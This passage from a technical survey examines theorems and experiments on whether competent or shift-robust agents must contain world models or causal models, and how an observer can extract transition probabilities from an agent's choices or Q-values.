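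They used a simpler extraction procedure than the one in the proof. The agent chooses between a run of N successes, which has probability pᴺ, and a run of m failures, which has probability (1−p)ᵐ. The observer changes the length of one run until the agent switches its choice. Suppose p is 0.8 and N is 10. Ten successes in a row have probability 0.107, one failure has probability 0.2, and two failures in a row have probability 0.04, so the agent switches when m goes from 1 to 2. The procedure takes the midpoint, m = 1.5, and solves p¹⁰ = (1−p)¹·⁵, which gives an estimate of 0.79 for p.

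With 500 steps of experience and runs of up to 10, the extracted probabilities were off by 0.171 on average. With 10,000 steps the average error was 0.066, and with runs of up to 600 it fell to 0.031. At every amount of experience and every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The experimenters instead measured the depth n up to which each agent kept its average failure rate below a given level. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, as the theorem predicts for an agent that meets its conditions.

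An agent can fail badly at a goal while its choice still yields a good estimate of the transition probability. Suppose it has seen a transition succeed in all five of its attempts and concludes that it always succeeds, when the true probability is 0.9. Asked to choose between 100 successes in a row and a single failure, it chooses the 100 successes. Its chance of achieving the goal is then about 0.00003, when it could have been 0.1, so by the theorem's standard the failure is almost total. Long runs magnify small errors in belief in this way, but the procedure reverses the effect by turning the choice into an estimate of about 0.98, which is only 0.08 too high.

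According to the appendix, each agent was designed to build a model of the transition probabilities from its experience. When it received a goal, it used the model to compute which of the two runs was more likely, and acted on the result. The extraction procedure used only the agent's choices and had no access to the model. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent was designed to build one. It is not evidence that an agent trained without a model would acquire one, although Richens and colleagues present the experiment as an application of their results to "real agents".

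The error figures are what one would expect from this design. For agents with 500 steps of experience, increasing the maximum length of the runs from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, because the procedure was converging on the agent's own model, which was wrong. With 20 times as much experience, the remaining error was five times smaller. The error in estimates from simple counts shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so 20 times as much data would make it about 4.5 times smaller.

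The theorem holds however the agent was trained, as long as it is competent at the required goals. Whether an observer can extract a model from agents produced by model-free training is an empirical question. Letcher and colleagues, including Richens, investigated it for agents that learn Q-values.

Their method uses the agent's values to solve the Bellman equation for the transition probabilities. Suppose an action can lead to either of two states, and for some goal the agent's values make arriving in them worth 1 and 0.5. If the agent's Q-value for the action is 0.9, the equation holds only if the first state follows with probability 0.8. With a third possible outcome, many sets of probabilities would fit, but the Q-values for a second goal provide another equation. In a finite environment with random outcomes, as many goals as there are states are enough for almost any choice of rewards.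 When every action has a fixed result, one goal is usually enough. However, Letcher and colleagues construct environments, with any number of states from four upwards, in which Q-values for a single reward never determine the transition probabilities, even if the observer has them for every policy and every discount factor.

Letcher and colleagues tested their method on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. A neural network learned Q-values for moving the fingertip to each of four positions, without training a world model. The Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the world model extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. This is probably because Q-learning trains values to be consistent from one step to the next, and extraction relies on this consistency more than on the values' overall accuracy.

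Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were close to optimal at goals outside the agent's training, such as reaching a particular joint velocity. When they varied network size, agents that performed better also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between an agent's return and the model's error.

These results are better evidence about model-free agents than the 20-state experiment, but they rely on a different extraction method. Letcher and colleagues used the agent's Q-values, policy and rewards, while the theorem of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's choices. The newer method does not cover model-free agents that learn a policy directly, without Q-values, and the 20-state experiment did not include any.

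## Which premises of the theorem can be weakened

Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that never randomise, see the whole state and perform near-optimally on every goal up to some depth. Few real agents meet even one of these conditions. Several papers from 2026 relax them, but in most cases the weaker premise either reduces accuracy or requires a new assumption.

### Agents that randomise

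In the original proof, the observer looks for the number k at which the agent switches from the high goal (more than k successes) to the low goal (at most k). If the agent randomises between the two goals, the observer has to look for the k at which the low goal becomes the more likely choice.

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose its goal and then makes the required attempts. If the best chance of achieving the low goal is F, the best chance of achieving the high goal is 1 − F, so the agent succeeds with probability F/2 + (1−F)/2 = 1/2, whatever F is. No policy can succeed with probability greater than 1, so the agent achieves at least half of the best possible probability and meets the condition for δ = 1/2 on all of these goals. Yet it would behave the same way whether the door always opened or never did.

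Cifuentes proves that the method works for any δ below 1/2. An agent that picks the better goal no more than half the time succeeds with probability at most 1/2, which is too low if the better goal's best chance is above 1/(2(1−δ)). Above that cut-off, the agent must favour the better goal. With δ = 0.2 the cut-off is 0.625. For ten pushes at a door that opens 30% of the time, the better goal has a chance of 0.617 at k = 2 and 0.650 at k = 3. The agent may favour either goal at k = 2 but must favour the low goal at k = 3, so the estimate is 0.2 or 0.3. An agent with the same failure rate that never randomises always yields 0.3. With δ = 0.45 the cut-off is 0.909, and the estimate can range from 0.1 to 0.5.

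For N attempts, the error is at most

√( 2p(1−p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log( 2(1−δ)/(1−2δ) )

L grows slowly at first, from 0.69 at δ = 0 to 1.8 at δ = 0.4, and becomes infinite at δ = 1/2. The bound also assumes that the observer knows the agent's probabilities. An observer who sees only what the agent does would have to ask the same question about 10,000 times to tell a 51/49 preference from an even one.

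The limit of 1/2 may not be fundamental. Cifuentes attributes it to goals with two incompatible options. Goals with three might expose guessing at failure rates above 1/2, because an agent that guessed would succeed only a third of the time.

### Hidden states

Cifuentes also extends the result to partially observable environments, where the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may not reveal it. Suppose a robot's camera is broken and shows the same grey image everywhere. According to the extended theorem, if the robot is competent at the goals, we can still infer from its choices how often the door opens.

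This is possible because moving at random is an optimal way to pursue these goals. A robot that picks actions at random will eventually stand in front of the door and push, and the push works as often as it would for a robot that can see. The goals have no deadline, so wandering doesn't reduce the robot's chance of success. Only the first action requires knowledge, and for that the robot needs to know only the door's probability p.

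Cifuentes needed the result about random policies first, because a memoryless rule that never randomises can get stuck when states look alike. If two states produce the same observation but require different actions on the way to a third, the rule gives the same action in both and the agent never reaches the third state, whereas an agent that moves randomly eventually does.

The extension also depends on goals that refer to the true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without finding out. If the goals refer to observations instead, the theorem fails. With the broken camera, "eventually see grey" always succeeds and "eventually see the kitchen" never does, whatever the transition probabilities are, so an optimal agent doesn't need to know anything about them. Cifuentes leaves open what an observer could recover when observations are informative but incomplete. This gap is important because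 an agent that learns outside a simulator usually has to judge from its observations alone whether it has succeeded.

### Goals with two alternatives

The goals in the original proof list every possible order of successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures, are enough. Richens and colleagues used goals of this kind in their experiment, but did not prove how accurate the estimates would be.

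For the earlier door with p = 0.3, one success has probability 0.3, three failures in a row have probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and four have probability 0.7⁴ = 0.240. An optimal agent therefore prefers one success to four failures in a row, but not to three. From these choices, the observer can conclude that p is at least (1−p)⁴ and at most (1−p)³, so p is between about 0.276 and 0.318. The new goals need a depth of 9, whereas the original goals, with ten attempts and a depth of 21, only narrow p to between about 0.26 and 0.36.

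Longer runs narrow the range further. The agent prefers six failures (0.118) to two successes (0.090), but it prefers two successes to seven failures (0.082), which raises the lower limit to about 0.295. In general, a choice between r successes and f failures shows whether log(1−p)/log p is above or below r/f. When f is n and r goes from 0 to n, these fractions are 1/n apart. Converting the result back into a probability multiplies the error by up to about 2 log n, so the final error is of order log n / n. This shrinks faster than the original bound of order 1/√n, although for a perfect agent the original goals already give an error of order 1/n.

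The number of possible goals with two alternatives still grows exponentially with depth, though no longer doubly exponentially. The proof uses only a few goals for each transition, and their number is proportional to n.

An imperfect agent's choices give a wider range for p. If the observer knows only that δ is at most 0.2, the choices about three and four failures place p between about 0.25 and 0.35. The proof covers imperfect agents only if they never randomise and δ is below 1/2, though the second restriction probably just simplifies the argument.

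The simpler goals are worse at detecting rare events. If p is below about 0.033, an optimal agent prefers 100 failures in a row to a single success, so the observer estimates p as zero. With the original goals and 100 attempts, the observer estimates p as zero only if p is below about 0.007.

### Competence on average

The theorem assumes that a single failure rate holds for every goal, which is a demanding premise. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a policy without memory or randomness is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which its failure rate is worse than δ. Because shortfalls multiply over long tasks, an agent with 90% of the best achievable chance of success at each of 20 successive stages has only about 12% of the best achievable chance overall.

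This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes the depth in advance. But Richens and colleagues also note that for any δ below 1, the extracted model becomes arbitrarily accurate as the depth grows. If Lu and colleagues' proposition is right, an imperfect memoryless agent can't keep the same δ as the depth grows, so the model extracted from it isn't guaranteed to become arbitrarily accurate.

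Lu and colleagues instead assess the agent one transition at a time. The agent chooses whether to aim for exactly r successes in N attempts or exactly r + 1. A perfect agent's choice shows whether the transition probability p is above or below (r+1)/(N+1), so ten attempts place a probability of 0.3 between 3/11 and 4/11. For an imperfect agent, the bound contains a term δp(1−p)/(1−2δ) that more attempts do not reduce. This term is about 0.026 for p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1. With many attempts, neighbouring numbers of successes become almost equally likely, so even a small failure rate allows the agent to choose either. Their certification procedure also requires the true probability as an input, so it can be used to audit an agent in a known environment but not to certify a model of an unknown one.

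*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) keeps the low and high goals but limits only the agent's average failure rate over all transitions and all values of k, rather than the worst case. The agent may randomise. The observer computes the estimate by adding up the agent's probabilities of choosing the high goal at every k, subtracting 1/2 and dividing by N, instead of looking for a switching point. A serious mistake at one value of k changes the sum by at most 1 and the estimate by at most 1/N, so a few failures have little effect on the estimate.

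For an average failure rate of δ̄, one version of the bound limits the average error to 1.73/√N + 1.5δ̄, plus a term of order 1/N. This can be a weak guarantee because most transitions in a large environment are impossible or very unlikely. In an environment with 20 states, the average transition probability is 1/20. An agent that always picks the low goal is right about every impossible transition, and with long goals its average failure rate is only about 5%. With 1,000 states, the rate would be about 0.1%. The observer would extract a probability of zero for every transition, so the model would be useless even though its average error would be small and within the bound. The original worst-case premise excludes this agent because it fails almost completely at some goals.

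### What an agent has to remember

Nayebi also has results, based on tests, for the case in which the extension by Cifuentes fails, where states are hidden and goals refer to observations. A test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as success, such as pushing the door and then seeing the next room. After any history of observations and actions, each test has some probability of success. The list of these probabilities for a chosen set of tests is the predictive state, which describes the agent's situation through forecasts instead of hidden variables. In a betting goal, the agent announces whether a test will succeed and then carries out the test's actions. It achieves the goal if the announcement was right.

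Suppose a robot has heard someone unlock a door in one history and lock it in another. Its camera shows the same closed door after both, but a push works 90% of the time after the first history and 10% after the second. If the robot's memory is in the same state after both, it must bet with the same odds, so its chances of betting wrongly after the two histories add up to 1. A wrong bet succeeds 10% of the time instead of 90%, which is a failure rate of 0.89 relative to the right bet, so the average over the two histories is 0.44. If cases like this make up a tenth of the evaluation, the robot's average failure rate over the whole evaluation must be at least 0.044. An agent that does better must have a memory that separates at least some of these histories.

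The theorem requires an agent to separate two histories only when they call for opposite bets with some confidence. If the push worked 90% of the time after one history and 60% after the other, the same bet would be best for both. The answer must also be likely yes for some bets and likely no for others, so that an agent can't do well by always giving the same answer. Separating histories does not amount to having a world model, because a complete recording of the past would separate them all without predicting anything.

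Nayebi proves that even perfect betting doesn't reveal the probabilities. For example, an environment might be set at random in advance to show the agent only zeros, with probability r, or only ones. For any r between 1/2 and 1, the best bet on every test is the one that would win if zeros appeared, so an observer who sees the agent's bets can't tell an environment with r = 0.6 from one with r = 0.9.

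Threshold bets solve this problem. The agent chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The observer varies that chance, much like varying the safe payoff for a single gamble. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's average failure rate. With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and at most 0.15 for an agent with an average failure rate of 1%.

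The observer still needs a separate series of bets for every test and every history. Extracting a model that can make new predictions by itself requires further assumptions:

- There is a finite list of core tests. For each action and observation, a fixed linear rule turns the core tests' probabilities into the probabilities of seeing that observation after that action and then passing each core test.
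- The observer can question the agent after as many histories as there are core tests, and the lists of probabilities for these histories are linearly independent.
- The agent's bets on the core tests and their one-step extensions are accurate enough for the observer to solve for the linear rules.

The last condition can be extremely strict. Suppose there are 10 core tests, 5 actions and 20 observations, and assume for convenience that each history makes one core test certain and the others impossible. The theorem then requires an average failure rate below about 1 in 80,000. Nayebi expects the linear assumptions to hold only in restricted settings, such as a finite workflow that an operator can reset.

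### Whether the goals presuppose a model

A critic could object that these proofs assume what they set out to show. The goals are bets on transition probabilities, and no agent can reliably choose between "more than three successes in ten" and "three or fewer" without some information about how likely a success is. If an agent must be good at such bets to count as general, then general agents will naturally know the odds. Cifuentes's analysis of hidden states supports this objection by showing that an agent moving at random needs to understand only one probability and some arithmetic. Lu and colleagues go further and define their goals so that the best achievable result depends on a single transition probability.

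The theorems are not circular, because an experimenter can measure how often an agent succeeds without knowing what information it has. They also show how accurate that information must be, which isn't obvious. The objection is really about whether competence at ordinary tasks requires accurate information, as competence at bets does.

Richens and colleagues reply that their proof needs only n simple goals, and that other sets of tasks would probably work too. But the n goals are all bets on one transition, and recovering the whole environment takes a set of bets for every transition. The goals are also easy to state, but nobody would give a robot a task like "get through the door once or fail three times in a row."

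Replacing the worst case with an average doesn't answer the objection either, because Nayebi averages only over the bets, and an agent could do useful work well and still fail at all of them. In the results for hidden states, the agent chooses only what to announce in a test, not the actions. Nayebi argues that this loses no generality, since any agent could privately commit to one of two plans. But the score depends only on the forecast, so these results are mainly about what good forecasters must know.

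A better reply is that ordinary decisions often involve bets. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. It should attempt the repair only if that is more likely to succeed than the search. A robot that makes this choice well for many machines and locations must have information about the odds. But each choice compares the results of long chains of transitions, and no one has proved that everyday choices like these determine the probability of each individual transition.

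Letcher and colleagues provide the best evidence that ordinary goals can be enough to recover a world model. In three versions of FourRooms, a small grid of connected rooms, they recovered a nearly perfect model from an agent's Q-values. This took one goal when every move had a fixed result, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, agents trained to reach particular velocities yielded almost the same model as agents trained to reach positions. But this evidence comes from Q-values, and it is still unknown whether an agent's choices for a few ordinary goals would be enough.

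### Deadlines, discounting and continuous states

A deadline can make the original method give badly wrong estimates. Suppose a robot must take a long route back to the door after each successful push, and the deadline is too short for four return trips. The robot then can't succeed five times in ten attempts, so at k = 4 it must pick the low goal, even if the door opens 90% of the time. The observer's estimate would be at most 0.4. To correct it, the observer would have to know how long the return trip takes, which depends on the rest of the environment.

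Discounting causes a similar problem because it makes slow routes worth less. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result for hidden states could fail under a time penalty, since moving at random would no longer be optimal. Letcher and colleagues allow discounting, because the Bellman equation they solve includes the discount factor, but they need the agent's Q-values.

In a continuous environment, an agent may never return to exactly the same state, so the observer can't ask for ten attempts from one position. Treating all nearby positions as one state introduces another error, because the chance of success may vary among them. Letcher and colleagues prove that Q-values can still determine the transition probabilities. If actions have fixed results, a finite number of goals is sometimes enough. If results are random and the reward is 1 within some distance of the goal and 0 elsewhere, the goals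 must cover the whole state space and a margin around it. If the reward instead falls off smoothly like a bell curve, the goals need only fill some region, however small.

The three extensions based on the low and high goals still require that the agent can always return to any state, but threshold bets do not. Each test happens once, has a fixed length and starts from the current history, so an observer can ask about a robot's fall from a loading dock even if the robot would not survive it. Threshold bets also work with deadlines and hidden states. However, they come closest to asking the agent for a probability, so the objection about bets applies most strongly to them.

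The theorems about transition probabilities also assume that those probabilities never change. If a door sticks more every winter, each of ten attempts spread over a year has a different chance of success, and the agent's choice reflects a mixture of those chances. Even a good estimate of that mixture may be wrong for the next push, and it doesn't show how the agent would respond if someone replaced the door.

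## Adapting to changed environments and the need for a causal model

An agent that knows the transition probabilities of its environment can still make bad decisions when someone changes that environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude that an agent needs a causal model to keep making good decisions after such changes without collecting new data. A causal model predicts what would happen if someone intervened on any part of the environment.

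### A ward where nobody has a fever

Suppose a doctor has to decide which patients to give an antibiotic. On the doctor's usual ward, 60% of patients have a bacterial infection. Of the infected patients, 90% have a fever, compared with 20% of the others. A patient with a fever therefore has an 87% chance of being infected, and a patient without one has a 16% chance. If treating an infected patient is worth as much as sparing an uninfected one, the best policy is to treat everyone who has a fever and nobody else.

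The doctor then moves to a ward where every patient has taken paracetamol, which removes the fever but leaves the infection. The old policy now treats nobody, although 60% of the patients are infected. Treating nobody is the right decision for 40% of them, while treating everyone would be right for 60%.

Richens and Everitt use a kind of causal model called a causal Bayesian network. It consists of a directed graph without cycles, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and a conditional distribution for each variable given its direct causes. In this example an arrow runs from infection to fever, and the joint distribution is

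P(infection, fever) = P(infection) × P(fever | infection)

An intervention replaces the distribution of one or more variables and leaves the other factors unchanged. Paracetamol, for example, replaces the second factor with the certainty of no fever, so the infection rate stays at 60%. A distributional shift occurs when the joint distribution differs between the environment where an agent learned and the one where it acts. Richens and Everitt study shifts caused by interventions.

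The same patient records also fit a model with the arrow reversed, in which 62% of patients have a fever and the fever determines the chance of infection. If that model were correct, removing every fever would cut the infection rate to 16%, and the doctor should treat nobody. The right policy on the second ward depends on which model is correct, but without further assumptions the doctor cannot work that out from the first ward's records, however many there are.

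### What Richens and Everitt prove

A decision task adds a decision and a utility to the causal model. The agent makes the decision after observing some of the variables, and the utility depends on the decision and on some of the variables. For example, the doctor observes fever and decides whether to treat the patient. The utility is 1 for treating an infected patient or not treating an uninfected one, and 0 otherwise. Regret here is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy, not the ratio that defines a failure rate.

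One of the theorems' two assumptions about the task is that the decision does not influence any environment variable that in turn influences the utility. The doctor's task satisfies this assumption if the utility depends on whether the patient was infected when the doctor decided. It would violate the assumption if the model included the later course of the infection, which the antibiotic changes.

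The other assumption, which Richens and Everitt call domain dependence, is that no single policy is best for every distribution of the environment variables. Formally, at least two distributions have different optimal policies. This rules out tasks where one treatment is best for every patient. It also rules out tasks where a doctor has a perfect blood test, and so can treat exactly the infected patients on any ward without knowing any probabilities. So in the tasks that remain, an agent needs causal knowledge only because it can't see everything that matters.

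The agent must cope with all "local" interventions, which change a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as removing every fever or raising every temperature by one degree. Describing such a rule doesn't require knowing the causal graph. The agent must also cope with mixtures, which apply different interventions with fixed probabilities, and with shifts that hide some of what it usually observes.

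For almost all tasks that meet these conditions, the optimal policies under all these shifts determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the utility, directly or through the decision. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible tasks. For example, in an exceptional task, a variable might affect how widely an outcome varies but not the expected utility of any decision, so the agent's choices would never reflect it.

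If an agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, its policies determine an approximate causal model. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. A correct causal model that includes all common causes is enough to compute an optimal policy for any describable shift and any utility that depends on the modelled variables. Small errors in the model's probabilities lead to proportional regret. A causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness, although "necessary" again means only that the agent's policy must contain the information in such a model.

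Earlier theory established what causal knowledge an agent needs if all its background assumptions are causal. That left open whether a neural network could adapt by relying on non-causal regularities. The new theorems avoid this gap because they assume only that the agent performs well.

### Inferring the causes from a switching point

The proof again relies on finding the point where an agent changes its choice, but the observer now varies the environment instead of the goal. Suppose the observer knows the doctor's utility function but none of the medical probabilities. The observer tells the doctor that each patient comes from the paracetamol ward with probability q, and otherwise from a ward where nobody has an infection or a fever. The doctor sees no fever in patients from either ward.

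The chance that a patient is infected is 0.6q, so an optimal doctor treats when this exceeds 0.5, which happens when q is above 5/6. The observer varies q, finds that the doctor starts treating at 5/6, and divides 0.5 by 5/6 to get the infection rate of 0.6. The observer then repeats this with wards where every patient has been given a fever. The doctor again starts treating at 5/6, so giving patients a fever leaves the infection rate at 0.6, which means that fever does not cause infection.

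To find out whether infection causes fever, the observer mixes patients from two wards, with a fraction q from a ward where everyone is infected and the rest from a ward where everyone has a fever but nobody is infected. Because 90% of the patients on the first ward have a fever, infected and uninfected patients are equally common among those with a fever when 0.9q = 1 − q, or q ≈ 0.526. The observer finds that the doctor changes decision at this q and computes (1 − q)/q = 0.9, the probability of fever given infection. A similar mixture gives a probability of 0.2 for uninfected patients, which completes the model.

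In larger models, the observer starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards. Suppose the observer already knows that contact with a sick relative raises the chance of infection from 0.3 to 0.9. If the doctor's switching point implies an infection rate of 0.6, half the patients must have had such contact. To tell a direct cause from a remote one, the observer holds fixed every other variable that could carry the influence. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the intuition that an agent that controls its utility despite disturbances must know how the direct causes affect that utility, then what affects those causes, and so on.

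An imperfect doctor may switch early or late. With a regret of up to 0.05, the switch in the first mixture can come anywhere between 0.79 and 0.875, which puts the estimated infection rate between 0.57 and 0.63. If fever raised the infection rate only from 0.60 to 0.62, the observer couldn't be sure that it had any effect. Richens and Everitt include an arrow only when the error ranges rule out its absence, so the extracted graph may lack weak influences but contains no false ones. They tested the extraction on 1,000 randomly generated tasks with two hidden binary variables. Even when the policies had relatively high regret, they recovered the causal structure much more accurately than they would have by guessing.

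### How demanding the premises are

An observer who knows none of the graph may have to find a switching point for each variable under every combination of the others' values. For ten binary variables that is 10 × 2⁹, or 5,120 switching points, and for twenty it is more than ten million. Many of the shifts this would require are also impossible to produce. For example, no hospital could make everyone on a ward have a fever without changing the infection rate.

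Richens and Everitt expect agents that adapt to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, but a less complete model. How much they need depends on the shifts. A doctor who works only on the usual ward and the paracetamol ward can choose correctly on both without knowing whether the infection rate is 55% or 80%. The doctor's policies on the two wards show that more than half the patients are infected, but little else about the rate.

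Another demanding premise is that someone tells the agent exactly which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because an agent that can cope with unknown shifts could also cope with known ones by ignoring the extra information. The argument is valid, but perhaps no agent can cope with the unknown shifts. Suppose the doctor doesn't know whether she is on the paracetamol ward or on a ward where nobody has an infection or a fever. The patients' temperatures are the same on both. Treating everyone gives a regret of 1 on the healthy ward, and treating nobody gives a regret of 0.2 on the paracetamol ward. Even if she randomises, she can't keep the regret below about 0.17 on both.

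*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes a more realistic way to handle unknown shifts. Its agent acts in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) and keeps a joint belief about the current state and which shift has occurred. A doctor who considered the two wards equally likely would put the chance of infection at 30% and treat nobody. Treating nobody is the best policy on average but not on the paracetamol ward, so the doctor still fails the theorem's test. The method starts from a causal model, so it shows how such a model can help without showing that an agent needs one.

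Trained systems often do not meet the theorem's premise, even when their training data include interventions. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that existing methods learn representations that predict much less consistently across ordinary and interventional data than they should. When paracetamol fixes a patient's temperature, for instance, the temperature no longer indicates whether they have an infection, but a network may still link the two. The performance gap correlated strongly with how badly a representation violated such independence, and a training method that enforces the independence improved robustness. This fits the theorem, since a system that has not learned the causal relations should fail under some shifts, but it also means we can infer little from the theorem about many existing systems.

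An agent can do without a causal model by collecting data after the shift. If the doctor could learn the test results of enough patients on the paracetamol ward, those results alone would show that treating everyone is best. Richens and Everitt cover this case by counting the new data as training data. If a learner adapts well to every shift, the original and new data together must then determine the causal model, but the learner need not have had that model before the shift.

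A causal model can still speed up the relearning. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020) compare models that run from a single cause to its effect with models that run the other way. They find that the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when the intervention is on the cause. If a vaccine cuts the infection rate to 20%, a doctor whose model runs from infection to fever has to update only that number. If the model runs from fever to infection, all three of its numbers change: the fever rate falls from 62% to 34%, and the infection rates with and without fever fall to 53% and 3%.

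### When decisions change the environment

Richens and Everitt assume that decisions don't influence the relevant variables, which excludes most control and reinforcement learning, including every robot in the earlier examples. They expected their result to hold without this assumption. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that agents must still have learned the causal model when their actions affect the environment, and give an algorithm that extracts the model from optimal policies.

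A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, describes what the observer has to know beforehand. In one example, an agent controls a sprinkler and knows the month. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The agent gets a reward for wet grass and a penalty for using the sprinkler. From the agent's policies under different shifts, the observer can work out how rain depends on the month. But the observer must already know how likely the grass is to be wet for each combination of rain and sprinkler, because the algorithm takes the direct effects of the decision as an input. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to recover a world model, since a world model predicts the effects of actions.

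For tasks with many steps, Ceriscioli and Mohan partly remove this limitation. They consider two consecutive steps, fix the policy for the earlier decision, and treat that decision as an ordinary variable. An observer can then infer from the agent's later choices how the earlier decision affected the next state. The observer still has to know any effects of a decision within its own time step, but can recover the transition function and the causal relations among variables at the same step.

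Inferring a causal model from an agent's policies requires the optimal policy under every mixture of shifts, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. The workshop version leaves agents with bounded regret to future work. It also assumes that the environment's rules stay the same over time. If an observer studied a farm on two consecutive days in the rainy season, irrigation would appear to have no effect on soil moisture, because rain would have already soaked the ground. To cover the dry season too, the observer must either include the date as a variable that shifts can change or obtain separate optimal policies for different times of year.

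### New goals and new environments

Richens and colleagues compare the causal theorem with their own result about agents that pursue many goals in one fixed environment. They argue that an agent needs to know the transition function to adapt to new goals, and that to adapt to new environments it also needs to know the causal relations among variables at the same time step, which the transition function does not determine.

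Suppose a patient's state each day is whether they have an infection and whether they have a fever. For every current state and treatment, the transition function gives the probabilities of the four possible combinations tomorrow. An agent can use these probabilities to plan for any goal about the patient, such as ending the fever by Friday or clearing the infection and then discharging the patient. It doesn't need to know whether tomorrow's infection causes tomorrow's fever or the other way round, since both causal graphs can produce the same four probabilities. But if the hospital starts giving everyone paracetamol, the two graphs predict different infection rates, and the agent needs to know which is right.

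From this, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. The comparison combines theorems about different kinds of task. Richens and Everitt's theorem excludes actions that change the state, so the comparison depends on extensions such as Ceriscioli and Mohan's. Richens and Everitt prove half of the comparison for the tasks their theorem covers. They show that an agent's optimal policies for one utility under all shifts contain enough information to compute optimal policies for any other utility over the same variables.

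The size of the difference depends on what the agent can do. If giving paracetamol is one of its own actions, the transition function already shows that the fever goes and the infection stays. The causal graph adds information only about interventions that the agent's actions don't reproduce. The length of a time step matters too. If fever takes several hours to follow infection, a transition function with hourly steps would show that infection comes first, which daily steps would conceal. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that transition functions contain some causal information, but leave open how much of it an agent needs to achieve many goals.

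## Containing a model, representing one and using one

If a robot bets correctly on whether a door will open, an observer can compute from its bets how often the door opens. But this calculation doesn't show how the robot chooses its bets. Saying that the robot "has" a model of the door could mean any of three things. Its policy contains a model if someone who knows only the policy can compute the transition probabilities from it. The robot represents a model if someone can read the probabilities from its internal state, such as the activations of a neural network (the numbers its units produce as it runs). It uses a model if it bases its choices on those probabilities, so that changing them would change its choices.

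Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it, and they draw no conclusions about what the agent knows. They changed the paper's title from *General agents need world models* to *General agents contain world models*. "Need" suggests that agents depend on the model when they act. "Contain" doesn't suggest this, but it does suggest that someone could find the model as an object inside the agent. "Determine" would be closer to the proof, which shows that a competent policy is compatible with only a narrow range of transition probabilities.

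### A table of right answers

Suppose an engineer knows every transition probability in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For each transition, the engineer works out the best first move for every goal involving ten attempts and stores it in a table. The row for a door that opens 30% of the time has eleven entries: "high" for k = 0, 1 and 2, and "low" from k = 3 onwards. A robot can run on this table and about 400 more entries, which give a move from each state towards every other state.

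An observer who finds the switch at 3 and divides by 10 gets 0.3, so the table contains a model, and a fairly compact one. It covers the 2,000 transitions with 22,000 one-bit entries (less than three kilobytes). That is about three times as many bits as a bare list of the switching points, which would take about 6,900.

It is debatable whether the table represents the model, since the position of the switch stands for the probability but no single entry does. The table clearly doesn't use the model. If the engineer changes the entry for k = 3 to "high", only the robot's answer to that question changes. By contrast, if a planning robot stores the number 0.3, changing it to 0.7 reverses the robot's answers at k = 3, 4, 5 and 6, and affects every other task that involves the door.

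This table covers only the goals that the extraction needs, and no table could cover all the goals in the theorem's premise. Ten attempts can produce 1,024 different sequences of success and failure, and each set of acceptable sequences is a different goal. That makes about 10³⁰⁸ goals for a single transition, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. An agent of any realistic size that is competent at all these goals must therefore compute its answers.

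*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes this kind of argument precise. A finite number of tests can show that a program isn't a lookup table, but only if the tester also knows the program's length. A table has to store every input-output pair it gets right, and even with the best possible encoding, N pairs with no repeated entries take at least 2N log₂(2N) bits. If a 10,000-bit program gives 502 different right answers to 502 different questions, it is not a table. An agent with only five actions repeats its outputs, and repeated outputs take fewer bits to store, so the tester needs more questions.

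Ruling out a table leaves many possibilities. A commenter on the post objects that most real programs mix tables with computation, and that the algorithm a program runs is what matters for predicting its behaviour. An agent could use a rule such as "bet on the door if it has opened more than k times in the last ten pushes", which is neither a table nor a simulation.

*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* asks for a proof that systems which reliably steer the world have a world model and a search process as separate parts, a much stronger result than showing that they contain a model. The search process would take in a goal and return a plan, and it would exchange information with the model only through queries. The post does not count proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues would not qualify.

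One commenter there describes an agent that plans well but never stores a model. It makes many random guesses about how the world works and scores each by how well it fits past observations. For each guess, it adjusts its plan slightly towards what would work better if that guess were true, in proportion to the score. Then it discards the guesses and draws new ones. The plan should end up the same as if the agent had first computed its overall beliefs and then planned with them, though this method takes more computation and the agent's memory never contains those beliefs. The agent does use models, but only temporary ones, most of them wrong. The commenter leaves open whether the most efficient agents would keep modelling and planning separate.

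### What the observer contributes

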